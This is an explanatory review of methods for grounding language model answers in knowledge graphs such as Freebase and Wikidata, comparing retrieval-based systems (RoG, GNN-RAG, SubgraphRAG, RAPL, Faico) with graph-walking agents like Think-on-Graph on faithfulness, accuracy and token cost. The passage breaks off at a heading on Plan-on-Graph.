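# Grounding language model answers in knowledge graphs: retrieval, agents, and the trade-off between faithfulness and efficiency

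## What does it mean to ground an answer in a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph is a database of facts in which named relations join entities such as people, places and works of art. One entry might link Vincent van Gogh to the Dutch town of Zundert through the relation "place of birth". Most of the research uses one of two large public graphs: Freebase, a collaboratively written database from the late 2000s, or Wikidata, which comes from the foundation that runs Wikipedia.

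A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, contains no such list of entries. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the facts it can state are stored somewhere in the numerical parameters it learned in training. Grounding an answer in a knowledge graph means looking up facts in the graph and having the model answer from them. *Search-on-Graph* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes the main advantage, which is that people can trace a fact in the graph, verify it and update it without changing the model's parameters.

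### Why language models state false facts

Sometimes the model never had the true fact. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of these errors, which researchers call hallucinations, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace them to two factors. The first is how much of the set of all true statements about the world the training data contains, so it covers missing knowledge. The second is how well the model learns the true statements in its training data and retrieves them when it generates text. A model can fail at this by producing the wrong date even though the training data held the right one. Knowledge also goes out of date, as Sun and colleagues point out. A model whose training data ends before an election will go on naming the previous officeholder.

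An older survey, *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023), adds that a model can also fail by misunderstanding the question for lack of context. A graph helps less with this failure, since a system that misreads a question will look up the wrong facts. The survey also cites experiments in which the models of the time did well on popular subjects but poorly on obscure ones, and larger models did no better on the obscure ones.

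A gap in knowledge becomes a false statement only if the model answers anyway, and current models differ widely in how often they do. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in late October was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

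Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 of every 100 questions correctly. Its 11% error rate applies only to the other 42, so it got about 5 wrong and left the rest unanswered or half answered. Argon gave fewer correct answers (48) but also fewer wrong ones (about 2). These rates do not carry over to everyday use because the questions are hard. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy for current models. A knowledge graph that holds the relevant fact can help both when a model would guess and when it would decline to answer.

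### One question, three hops

The basic unit of a knowledge graph is the triple (e, r, e′), which consists of an entity, a relation, and a second entity or value. An example is (Van Gogh, place of birth, Zundert). Sun and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Vincent van Gogh's birth country?" to show how triples combine.

Before the search can start, a program has to match the name in the question to an entry in the graph, a step called entity linking. "Van Gogh" might mean the painter, his brother Theo or the museum in Amsterdam, and Freebase distinguishes such entries with identifiers (the painter's is m.07_m2). The search starts from the matched entity, which is called the topic entity or, in some papers, the seed entity.

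A hop is one step along a relation from an entity to its neighbour. The example takes three hops, and the triples along the way form a reasoning path:

Van Gogh → *place of birth* → Zundert → *contained by* → Netherlands → *capital* → Amsterdam

Any current language model could probably produce "Amsterdam" from memory. The path lets a reader check the answer and, if it is wrong, see whether the error is in the birthplace, the country or the capital.

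The length of a path depends on how the graph's builders arranged their facts. In a graph with a direct "country of birth" relation, the same question would take two hops. Here the search has to pass through a town that isn't in the question, along a relation, "contained by", that shares no words with the question. Triples have a direction, but a search can follow them either way. Going backwards along "place of birth" from Zundert leads to everyone in the graph who was born there.

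Some facts, such as a marriage between two people on a particular date, do not fit into a single triple. Freebase adds an extra node for such a fact, so getting from one spouse to the other takes two hops. Wikidata attaches the date to the triple as a qualifier. A method that works on one graph may therefore need changes before it works on the other.

The main difficulty is the number of irrelevant paths. Countries and celebrities can have thousands of connections in these graphs. Even if every entity had only 50 neighbours, there would be 125,000 three-hop paths from Van Gogh, and nearly all of them would be useless for this question.

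### The task and how papers score it

The research field is called knowledge graph question answering. Sun and colleagues define the task as finding the set of entities in a graph that answer a question, given the question, the graph and the topic entities that the question mentions. The full task also includes entity linking, which matches mentions in the question to entities in the graph. Sun and colleagues follow earlier work in skipping this step and use the correct links that come with the test sets. Scores from such experiments therefore leave out the linking errors that a system in real use would face.

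Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, write the task as a function, a = f(q, G), and then split it into two parts:

P(a | q, G) = Σ P(a | q, w) · P(w | q, G)

The sum runs over reasoning paths w. The term on the right is the probability that the system finds path w, given the question and the graph. The term before it is the probability that the model gives answer a once it has that path. So a system can fail by not finding the path through Zundert, or by finding it and still answering "Rotterdam".

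Many questions have several correct answers, which complicates scoring. For example, "Which countries border Switzerland?" has five: Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Liechtenstein. Luo and colleagues use a version of the hit rate that gives full credit if any correct answer appears anywhere in the output. The stricter F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the output that is correct and recall (R) is the share of the correct answers that the output contains.

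| Output | Hit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Germany, France, Spain | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Twenty European countries, including the right five | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| The right five and nothing else | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four outputs count as hits, including the one that names fifteen wrong countries. Under a related score, Hits@1, only the first answer counts, so "Spain, Germany, France" would score 0 on Hits@1 and 1 under the looser rule. Papers also differ in how closely an answer must match the reference, so two hit rates are comparable only if they were computed under the same rules.

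The gap between hit rate and F1 can be large. One version of Luo and colleagues' system had a hit rate of 92.6% and an F1 of 73.2% on the WebQSP test set. It nearly always included a correct answer, but many of its answer lists left out correct entries or contained wrong ones.

The two test sets that appear most often in this literature are WebQSP (WebQuestionsSP) and CWQ (ComplexWebQuestions). WebQSP questions are short, such as "where is jamarcus russell from". CWQ questions need longer chains of facts. Some chain one fact onto another, like the Van Gogh example, and others require combining two conditions, comparing values or finding the largest or earliest of something. Both sets use Freebase, and both contain errors. A third set, GTSQA, uses Wikidata.

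Models can answer many of these questions without a graph. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the questions directly, it answered 68.4% of WebQSP and 51.7% of CWQ correctly. With access to Freebase through their search method, it reached 91.3% and 75.1%. This gain is good evidence that the graph helps, but because the model can answer many questions without it, a high score does not show that any particular answer came from the graph.

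### Formal queries and the two newer families

The oldest way to answer such questions with a graph is to translate them into a formal query, which the database then executes. The usual query language is SPARQL. With simplified names, the Van Gogh question looks like this:

```
SELECT ?capital WHERE {
  VanGogh   placeOfBirth  ?town .
  ?town     containedBy   ?country .
  ?country  capital       ?capital .
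}
```

The terms with question marks are blanks, and the database returns every way of filling them that fits the stored triples. It executes the query exactly, so a correct query finds every answer the graph contains. The database can also count, filter and sort. These operations are harder for language models that search the graph themselves. On CWQ, Sun and colleagues' system scored 75.1% overall but only 56.9% on superlative questions, which require it to collect all the candidates and compare them.

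The weakness is that the query writer, whether a person or a program, must know the graph's vocabulary. A program that writes "countryOfBirth" for a graph with no such relation gets an empty result, even if it interpreted the question correctly. Later systems reduce this problem. ChatKBQA, for example, has a language model draft the query and then looks up the closest matching names in the graph. The approach is still in use. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists ChatKBQA and several other systems under the execution of grounded queries. But comparisons often omit the approach. Sun and colleagues leave it out of theirs because such methods need training for each task and their own method needs none.

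Luo and colleagues sort most of the other methods into two families. One family, retrieval-based methods, uses a separate program called the retriever to pick out triples or paths that look relevant to the question and add them to the language model's input before it answers. For the Van Gogh question, the retriever might pass on a hundred triples, and the model can ground its answer only if the three that matter are among them. These methods depend on the retriever, which may handle unfamiliar kinds of question poorly or ignore the graph's structure.

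In agent-based methods, the language model does the searching. The model receives a list of Van Gogh's relations, chooses "place of birth", gets back Zundert, and continues from Zundert's relations until it can answer. It doesn't need the graph's vocabulary beforehand, because each step shows which relations exist. But each step usually takes at least one more call to the model, and the calls add up, making answers expensive and slow.

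Researchers compare these methods on faithfulness and efficiency. Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer and its stated reasoning are based on facts in the graph, and researchers test it at several levels. Efficiency concerns how much time and how many model calls and tokens each answer takes.

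## How do retrieval-based methods choose the facts they show the model?

In these methods, the retriever's selection is all that the reader, the language model that writes the answer, gets to see of the graph.

One question from CWQ will serve to compare the methods: "The people from the country that contains Nord-Ouest Department speak what languages today?" It takes two hops to answer:

Nord-Ouest Department → *contained by* → Haiti → *languages spoken* → Haitian Creole and French

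Most methods start by extracting the part of the graph around the topic entity, here Nord-Ouest Department, and the retriever chooses from the triples in that part. The number of triples grows quickly with each hop. In *Faico*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched Freebase outwards from the topic entities of about 3,500 CWQ questions. At a depth of five hops, the search returned more than 128,000 triples for nearly half the questions. At around 15 tokens per triple, that is about two million tokens of text for a single question.

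### Matching triples to the wording of the question

The simplest design is dense triple retrieval. It relies on an embedding model, a program that turns a piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The retriever computes a vector for each candidate triple τ and one for the question q. It then scores each triple by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

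score(τ) = cos(q, τ)

The retriever gives the language model a list of the highest-scoring triples, perhaps a hundred. This design needs no training on graph questions because it can use ready-made embedding models.

Dense triple retrieval works much better for one-hop questions than for two-hop questions. Li, Miao and Li (2024) used it as a baseline in *Simple Is Effective* and checked whether the top 100 triples contained the correct answers. On average, they contained 94.3% of the answers to one-hop WebQSP questions, but only 25.3% of the answers to two-hop questions.

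The Haiti question, for example, never mentions Haiti, and the retriever compares each triple with the question separately. The triple (Haiti, languages spoken, French) therefore scores about as high as a triple about the languages of Canada or Senegal. Only the other triple, which places Nord-Ouest Department in Haiti, shows that Haiti is the right country.

The relation needed to answer a question may also look nothing like the question. *GNN-RAG* (Mavromatis and Karypis, 2024) gives the example of a WebQSP question about who makes the laws. The relation that leads to the answer is named "jurisdiction.bodies", which contains no word about laws or making them. A retriever has to learn such connections from examples.

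### Training labels from shortest paths

Those examples are hard to get because a typical training set contains questions and their answers but does not mark which triples connect them. Researchers usually create the labels with a program that searches the graph from each training question's topic entity to the known answer. The program labels the shortest path, or paths if several tie, as evidence and everything else as irrelevant. The retriever then learns to predict these labels from the question, since it will not have the answer when it is in use.

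Labeling the shortest paths as correct can mislead the retriever, because a path can lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What movie with film character named Woodson did Tupac star in?" The answer is *Gridlock'd*. One two-hop path gets there through Tupac's acting role and another through a music recording. Both are labeled correct, so the retriever also learns to look for recordings when the question is about acting. In other cases, the path that matches the question is longer than the shortest one, so it is labeled irrelevant.

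### Reasoning on Graphs: a plan of relations

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, introduced a method, RoG, that chooses relations before it retrieves any triples. (The same group later wrote *Graph-constrained Reasoning*.) A language model reads the question and generates a relation path, which is a reasoning path with the entities left out. For the Haiti question, a good one would be:

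*first-level division of* → *languages spoken*

A plan for the search can be made of relations. One advantage is that Freebase has only about 20,000 relations, compared with some 88 million entities. Relations also change less often than facts about entities, so the same plan will retrieve the new facts after someone updates the graph.

The scoring formula resembles the one for the general task, except that the sum runs over relation paths z:

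P(a | q, G) = Σ P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q)

P(z | q) is the probability that the model generates plan z from the question alone. The other term is the probability that it gives answer a once it has the paths in graph G that fit the plan. A plan's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(z | q) = P(r₁ | q) · P(r₂ | q, r₁)

If the model gives "first-level division of" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "languages spoken" a probability of 0.5, the plan scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. RoG keeps the three most probable plans. The other two might use "contained by" for the first step or "official language" for the second.

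Next, an ordinary search program starts at Nord-Ouest Department and follows each plan through the graph. The plan above matches two paths, both through Haiti, one ending at Haitian Creole and the other at French. The program writes out all the paths it finds as text, and the reader answers from them. If the model generates a plan that matches nothing in the graph, the search returns no paths for it.

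The planner and the reader are the same model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which Luo and colleagues trained on both tasks. For planning, the training minimises

L = −(1/|Z*|) Σ log P(z | q)

where Z* is the set of relation paths that the shortest-path shortcut labels as correct. Each of them has equal weight, so in the Tupac example the model would learn the recording plan as thoroughly as the acting plan.

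The retrieved paths contain many wrong answers, which the reader has to remove. Luo and colleagues tested this by taking out the reader and counting the end of every retrieved path as an answer. On CWQ, this cut precision from 57.7% to 18.9%. It also raised recall from 58.2% to 67.9%, so the reader had been removing some correct answers too.

RoG's published scores are somewhat too high. Its training data combined WebQSP and CWQ, and Li and colleagues found that more than half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in the CWQ training set. When they retrained RoG on each set separately, its hit rate fell from 86.7% to 82.2% on WebQSP and from 61.9% to 60.6% on CWQ.

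### GNN-RAG: candidate answers first

GNN-RAG finds likely answers first and then looks up the paths that lead to them. For the first step it uses a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each entity from the vectors of its neighbours. The network repeats the calculation in several layers, and in each layer it updates entity v as follows:

new h(v) = ψ( old h(v), Σ ω(q, r) · m )

Here h(v) is the entity's vector, m is the message from a neighbour along relation r, and the weight ω(q, r) measures how relevant that relation is to the question. The function ψ combines the old vector with the sum of the messages. With three layers, information can travel three hops, so the vector for "French" can reflect both that French is a language of Haiti and that Haiti contains Nord-Ouest Department.

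The network gives each entity a probability of being an answer. GNN-RAG keeps the entities above a threshold and extracts the shortest paths to them from the topic entity. The reader receives these paths as text, as in RoG. Mavromatis and Karypis trained the network on entities labeled as answers or non-answers, so this step needed no path labels. But the reader still receives shortest paths, so even if the network correctly picks *Gridlock'd*, the evidence may include the path through the music recording.

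Mavromatis and Karypis measured how often each method retrieved at least one correct answer on WebQSP. On two-hop questions, GNN-RAG's network did so 88.5% of the time, against 82.1% for RoG. On one-hop questions, RoG was ahead, with 87.1% against 82.4%. They say this is because a one-hop question depends mostly on matching its wording to the right relation, which language models do better. In the question about making laws, the network missed "jurisdiction.bodies" but RoG's planner found it.

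The number of layers in the network also mattered. A network with one layer covered only 79.8% of the two-hop questions, and the paths it retrieved came to a median of 2,582 tokens, compared with 357 for a network with three layers.

### SubgraphRAG: a score for every triple

RoG and GNN-RAG pass whole paths to the language model. SubgraphRAG, which Li and colleagues propose, scores each triple near the topic entities separately and passes on the highest-scoring ones, whatever shape they form. This suits questions that a single path cannot answer. For instance, to find the most famous painting by a contemporary of both Michelangelo and Raphael, a system needs facts that branch out from two topic entities.

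The probability of selecting a set of triples S is a product over all the candidates:

P(S | q, G) = ∏ p(τ | q, d) · ∏ (1 − p(τ | q, d))

The left-hand product covers the triples in S and the right-hand product covers the ones left out. Because the probabilities are independent, the retriever can compute them all in one parallel pass and keep the K highest. K is 100 in most of the experiments. Each probability comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small and simple neural network:

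p(τ | q, d) = MLP[ q ; head ; relation ; tail ; d ]

The first four inputs are text embeddings of the question and the triple's three parts. The last, d, describes where the triple lies in relation to the topic entities, which is the information that dense triple retrieval lacks. To compute it, a program gives each topic entity the value 1 and every other entity the value 0. Then it replaces each entity's value with the average over the triples that point to it:

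new s(e) = mean of old s(e′) over all triples (e′, r, e)

It repeats this for a few rounds, does the same against the direction of the triples, and keeps the values from every round. The vector d joins the values of the triple's two entities.

Li and colleagues list ten retrieved triples for the Haiti question, which can serve as a worked example. Nord-Ouest Department starts with the value 1. Four triples point to Haiti, and two of them come from Nord-Ouest Department, so Haiti's value after the first round is 0.5. The two triples that point to French both come from Haiti. French therefore has the value 0 after the first round and 0.5 after the second, which marks it as two hops from Nord-Ouest Department.

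The triple (Haiti, languages spoken, French) is now a good match because its text fits "speak what languages" and its distance values show that it continues from Nord-Ouest Department. A triple about the languages of Senegal would have similar text but different distance values. The retrieved triples include both Haitian languages and the link from Nord-Ouest Department to Haiti. The reader, an ordinary language model without extra training, gets these triples with a worked example and a request to explain its answer. In the published example, it first identifies the country as Haiti and then gives both languages.

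The network learns from shortest paths, with the triples on them as positive examples and all others as negative. Li and colleagues then measured what each part of the design adds. The table gives the percentage of shortest-path triples that appeared in the top 100 on CWQ, by the number of hops in the question.

| Retriever | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 or more hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense triple retrieval, no training | 62.9 | 44.2 | 33.3 |
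| Trained network, text only | 65.1 | 69.0 | 53.4 |
| Trained network, text and a marker for topic entities | 85.4 | 75.0 | 56.0 |
| SubgraphRAG (adds distances) | 83.1 | 82.0 | 62.6 |

Training alone, without structural information, brings most of the improvement on two-hop questions. Adding the distances improves results by 7 points on both two-hop and longer questions, but makes them slightly worse on one-hop questions. Adding a graph neural network often made the results worse. The comparison gives the trained retrievers an advantage because they learned from the same kind of label that the test uses. But when GPT-4o chose the relevant triples instead, SubgraphRAG still retrieved 84.0% of them on CWQ, compared with 56.7% for dense triple retrieval.

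### Newer retrievers keep the facts connected

A retriever that scores triples separately can keep a fact but drop the one that connects it to the question. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What country bordering France contains an airport that serves Nijmegen?" The answer is Germany, which contains Weeze Airport, just across the border from the Dutch city of Nijmegen. The retriever might keep the fact that Germany borders France but drop the fact that Weeze Airport is in Germany. The model's input would then contain the answer but no evidence for it.

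Yao and colleagues try to solve this problem with a retriever called RAPL and also change the training labels. Their program collects paths up to two hops longer than the shortest path, and GPT-4o picks those that fit the meaning of the question. In the Tupac example, GPT-4o should keep the acting path and reject the recording path.

RAPL also rearranges the graph so that each triple becomes a node, with a link to every triple that can follow it. For the Haiti question, (Nord-Ouest Department, contained by, Haiti) links to (Haiti, languages spoken, French). A graph neural network computes vectors for these triples. The retriever then builds a path by choosing a starting triple and repeatedly adding one that follows the last, until it selects a "stop" node. Because the links run in one direction, information from later triples would not normally reach earlier ones, so RAPL runs a second network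 over the reversed links, a step the paper calls look-ahead.

The ablations, in which Yao and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time, suggest that look-ahead matters more than the labels. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, look-ahead raised F1 on CWQ from 51.9% to 56.8%, while replacing shortest-path labels with GPT-4o's choices raised it from 54.7% to 56.8%. GPT-4o's labels made less difference on WebQSP, and labels from the weaker GPT-4o-mini were no better than shortest paths on either test set. Shortest-path labels therefore do some harm, but improving on them takes a capable model and brings a modest gain. The order of the facts also matters. When the researchers shuffled the triples from RAPL's paths before giving them to the reader, F1 on CWQ fell for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

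RAPL also seemed to transfer to new questions better than SubgraphRAG. Training on WebQSP alone instead of CWQ lowered RAPL's F1 on CWQ by 3.1%, and SubgraphRAG's by 17.4%. But the two test sets share many questions, so this is weak evidence of how RAPL would do on an unfamiliar graph.

Lin, Luo and colleagues use a related design without special labels or rearranged graphs. In *Stepwise Contrastive Reasoning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs*, they train a small retriever on shortest paths to move through the graph one entity at a time. At each step, the retriever compares the question with the current entity and its neighbours, moves to the best match, and adds that entity's name to the question for the next comparison. After the first step, the Haiti question would include the word "Haiti", which dense triple retrieval could not supply. The retriever stops when the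 current entity is the best match. It follows several paths in parallel and passes up to ten of them to the reader.

Faico (Cheng et al., 2026) returns to RoG's idea of predicting relations, but predicts them as an unordered set. For the Nijmegen question, the set is "airports", "contained by" and "adjoins". A language model generates the names, while a prefix tree containing every relation name in the graph blocks any continuation that would not lead to one.

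A search program then collects every path from the topic entity that uses only these relations, each at most k times. With k = 1, it can go from Nijmegen to Weeze Airport, then to Germany, and then to France and Poland. It stops there because it has used all three relations. The limit works because questions rarely need the same relation twice. With this limit, the retriever doesn't need a fixed depth or a ranking of individual triples.

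Cheng and colleagues tested the relation generator and the search by replacing each with simpler alternatives. They replaced the generator with ordinary fine-tuning or a language model that reranks candidates, and the search with one that limits depth and width to three. In another version, the limit on each relation applied to the whole subgraph instead of each path. The replacements cut Hits@1 on WebQSP by 6.4% to 27.9%. Changing the search reduced recall much more than precision, which is consistent with the simpler searches finding some of the answers but missing the rest.

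Faico's labels come from the SPARQL queries that accompany the test sets, so they avoid the errors of shortest paths. However, someone has to write such queries for the training questions, and few graphs have them. Faico is also weaker on relations that were not in its training data. On GrailQA, a Freebase test set where 56.2% of the questions involved such relations, its Hits@1 was 68.4%. The best competitor, Paths-over-Graph, which calls a language model during the search, reached 79.0%.

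It is also possible to break up the question instead of changing the retriever. In work by Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar (2025), in *DAGR*, a language model splits the question into simpler ones, such as "Which country contains Nord-Ouest Department?" and "What languages do people speak there?" The system answers them in order and adds each answer to the next subquestion before it searches. It scores every entity and relation x in the graph with a weighted average:

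score(x) = α · cos(x, full question) + (1 − α) · cos(x, subquestion)

(The formula appears in the paper with the two weights swapped, but the description of the experiments fits only this order.)

The weight α sets the balance between the subquestions and the full question. Shifting weight toward the subquestions made the retrieved graph more likely to contain the answer, but also made it sparser and sometimes split it into disconnected pieces. Accuracy was best with α between 0.4 and 0.8. With Llama 2 13B as the reader, the method scored 58.1% on CWQ, compared with 54.6% for G-Retriever, an earlier system that searches with the full question only. The gain was about one point on WebQSP, where most questions have a single hop and so leave little to split.

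### How many facts should the reader get?

Every retriever also needs some way to set how many facts it selects. A larger selection is more likely to contain the evidence, but it also contains more irrelevant facts, which can make the model's answers worse. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini random triples that did not include the answer, its hit rate on WebQSP fell to 49.6%, from 71.0% with no triples. Some of this drop may be reasonable behaviour, since the model was instructed to answer from triples that did not contain the answer.

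Too many relevant facts can hurt too. When Mavromatis and Karypis combined the paths from GNN-RAG with those from RoG, F1 on WebQSP rose from 71.3% to 73.5%. When they added the paths from a second graph neural network, F1 fell to 72.3%. RoG keeps only three plans for a similar reason. Using more plans retrieved more of the correct answers, but the extra paths added noise, and the final F1 hardly improved.

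How many retrieved facts a language model can handle depends on the model. As Li and colleagues increased the number of triples from SubgraphRAG, the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got clearly worse, while those of GPT-4o-mini improved. Lin and colleagues also found a difference between smaller and larger models. With their retrieved paths, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters had a hit rate of 86.5% on WebQSP, nearly as high as the 88.8% of the largest Qwen3 model they tested, but its F1 was 51.0%, against 72.0%. Both models usually named a correct answer, but the small one was much worse at leaving out wrong ones.

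A more precise retriever therefore helps weak readers most. RAPL passes on about 52 triples per CWQ question in its largest setting, roughly half as many as SubgraphRAG. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, F1 was 56.8% for RAPL and 47.2% for SubgraphRAG. With GPT-4o, the scores were nearly equal, at 58.8% and 59.1%. Selecting too few triples is also risky. When RAPL passed on 29 triples instead of 39, the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 56.1% to 48.6%. GPT-4o-mini lost less than a point, perhaps because it could supply some of the missing facts from its training.

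Selecting more triples may lead even a strong model to give more wrong answers, which the hit rate does not measure. Li and colleagues also used a score that penalises wrong answers more than missing ones. On the CWQ questions whose answers are in the graph, going from 100 to 500 triples raised GPT-4o-mini's hit rate from 70.0% to 72.8% but lowered this score from 64.2 to 62.8.

Most of these methods use a fixed selection size for every question, but in Faico the size depends on which relations it predicts and how many facts match them. It gave the model an average of 57 triples per question on WebQSP and 102 on CWQ, where the questions are more complex.

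## How do agent-based methods walk the graph, and why does the cost grow?

A retriever has to choose facts for the Haiti question before Haiti has been identified. An agent can look up Nord-Ouest Department, find that Haiti contains it, and then look up Haiti's languages. But the language model has to read new text at every step, and for some entities there is a lot of it.

Most of these agents are training-free, which means that they use a language model as it is and guide it with written instructions and a few worked examples. (Some newer ones, such as *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026), train the model by reinforcement learning.)

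### Think-on-Graph: a beam search run by a language model

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the agent that later papers most often use for comparison. It uses beam search, a standard way to explore a graph without following every path. In each round, the program extends its current paths by one step, scores the results and keeps only the N best, where N is the beam width. A formula or a small program usually does the scoring, but in Think-on-Graph the language model does it.

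After the model has picked out the topic entities, each round of the search has five steps:

1. **Search relations.** For the entity at the end of each path, two ready-made SPARQL queries fetch the names of all relations that lead out of it or into it.
2. **Prune relations.** The model reads the question and the list of relations, picks the most useful ones and scores them from 0 to 1. The N best paths survive.
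3. **Search entities.** Another query fetches the entities to which the surviving relations lead.
4. **Prune entities.** The model scores these entities, and again the N best paths survive. Each path is now one triple longer.
5. **Check the evidence.** The model reads the paths and answers yes or no to the question of whether they are sufficient.

After a "yes", one more call to the model produces the answer. After a "no", the next round starts from the new entities. If the search reaches its maximum depth D without a "yes", the model answers from memory alone.

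In Sun, Xu and colleagues' example, the question is which party has the majority in the country where Canberra is located. In the first round, the model keeps the relations "capital of", "country" and "territory". Two of them lead to Australia and one to the Australian Capital Territory. These triples don't include a party, so the search continues. The graph has no "majority party" relation for Australia, so a formal query that relied on one would fail. The agent finds that Anthony Albanese is the prime minister, and the model supplies his party from memory. Step 5 allows this because the model is instructed to judge whether the triples and its own knowledge are enough together. The answer is correct, but the graph supports only part of it.

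Keeping several paths is important for accuracy. When Sun, Xu and colleagues used only the most plausible path as evidence in each round, accuracy with ChatGPT fell from 76.2% to 46.1% on WebQSP and from 58.8% to 30.1% on CWQ. With GPT-4 and three paths, Think-on-Graph reached 82.6% on WebQSP. Its two variants scored 67.6% and 69.5% on CWQ, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which variant got which score. GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a graph scored 67.3% on WebQSP and 46.0% on CWQ.

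### How many calls does a question take?

Each path has its own list of candidates, so pruning the relations takes up to N calls to the model and pruning the entities takes up to N more. The check at the end of the round adds one. After D rounds, the final answer takes one last call, so the maximum is

calls = 2ND + D + 1

With the standard width of 3 and depth of 3, the method makes 2 × 3 × 3 + 3 + 1 = 22 calls, compared with one for a model that answers directly.

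Most questions take fewer than 22 calls because the search ends once the model judges the evidence sufficient. Sun, Xu and colleagues measured averages of 14.3 calls on CWQ and 11.2 on WebQSP. On SimpleQuestions, where a single triple answers each question, the average was still 8.7. One round plus the answer takes at most eight calls, so some of these searches must have continued past the one hop they needed.

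Pruning accounts for 18 of the 22 calls, and Sun, Xu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce that number. In one variant, the model prunes the relations but continues from randomly chosen entities, which lowers the maximum to ND + D + 1, or 13 calls. The idea is that entities reached by the same relation are usually of the same type, so they have similar relations. Accuracy on WebQSP fell only from 76.2% to 75.1%.

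Another variant uses a small text-similarity model for all the pruning. The language model then only checks the evidence and writes the answer, which takes D + 1 calls, or four. But accuracy on WebQSP fell to 66.3%, and widening the beam from three paths to five recovered only about two points. A small model that compares wording has the same problem as dense triple retrieval, since the right relation is often worded very differently from the question.

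The language model could also prune all N lists in a single call. This would reduce the maximum to 3D + 1, or ten calls, but each call would contain a longer list.

### Turns and the amount read at each turn

The number of calls does not determine the cost by itself, because one call may involve a few hundred tokens and another a hundred thousand. The total the model reads is roughly the number of turns times the amount it reads per turn. How fast this total grows depends on whether the agent keeps its history.

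Think-on-Graph mostly does without one. A pruning call contains the instructions, the question and the current list of candidates, but not the lists from earlier rounds. If the instructions and question take p tokens and each list takes s tokens, then T calls read about

T · (p + s)

Other agents keep everything they have retrieved and send it to the model again with every call. The first call then reads p tokens, the next p + s, the one after that p + 2s, and so on. The total is

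T · p + s · T(T − 1) / 2

Suppose that p is 1,000 tokens and s is 2,000. Without a history, the model reads 15,000 tokens over five calls and 30,000 over ten. With a history, it reads 25,000 tokens over five calls and 100,000 over ten, so doubling the number of calls quadruples the number of tokens read.

Published token counts can understate this growth. The agents in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) sent a growing history back to the model over 11 to 15 turns, but the paper's main comparison counts each token only once per question. This count measures how much of the data the agent saw. Providers also charge for the repeated tokens, although many charge less for text that their servers have processed recently.

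The tokens a model writes also matter, especially for speed, because a model can process its input in parallel but has to generate its output one token at a time. In a biomedical test in *MolBioKG* (2026), Think-on-Graph wrote the most tokens of any method because it scores candidates before it commits to a path. The agent Adapt-KG read the most tokens but was still the fastest of the methods that search with tools. The times are only a rough guide, since they also depended on how busy the shared computers were.

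### Why highly connected entities are the hard case

How much the model has to read per turn depends on the entity. A minor village might have a dozen relations, which take few tokens to list, but many entities have hundreds (Terrenzi and Ayvaz, 2026, *Delegate or Pay*). Freebase's relation names are also long, such as "government.government_office_or_title.office_holders". At 12 tokens each, 300 of them would take 3,600 tokens, and a beam of width 3 might need three such lists in one round. Each relation can then lead to hundreds or thousands of entities.

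Putting the whole neighbourhood in one prompt takes even more tokens. *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025) measured this on graphs whose entries are long texts. In a graph of Wikipedia articles, a prompt with the direct neighbours of one entry took an average of 202,500 tokens, and a prompt with everything within two hops took 1,157,000. An agent that requested individual items used 61,700. Triples are much shorter than articles, but their number also grows with each hop.

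An agent at a highly connected entity can therefore either show the model every candidate, which uses many tokens, or prune the list and risk discarding the answer, as Terrenzi and Ayvaz describe.

The risk is high because the agent often has to prune before it has the information it needs. *Chain-of-Relations* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives the example "Which directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" The graph lists 97 winners. A beam of width 3 keeps three and drops the other 94, along with every director who worked only with those 94. The agent can't tell from the winners which to keep, since all 97 satisfy the condition. In Think-on-Graph, later rounds start only from the surviving paths, so the search can't return to the ones it dropped.

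*Paths-over-Graph* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also notes that looking only one hop ahead can exclude correct answers too early, a problem that *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph* calls "search space truncation bias". A wider beam reduces the risk but adds model calls and text to read in every round. The agents that followed Think-on-Graph deal with this trade-off in different ways.

### Plan-on-Graph: sub-goals and backtracking

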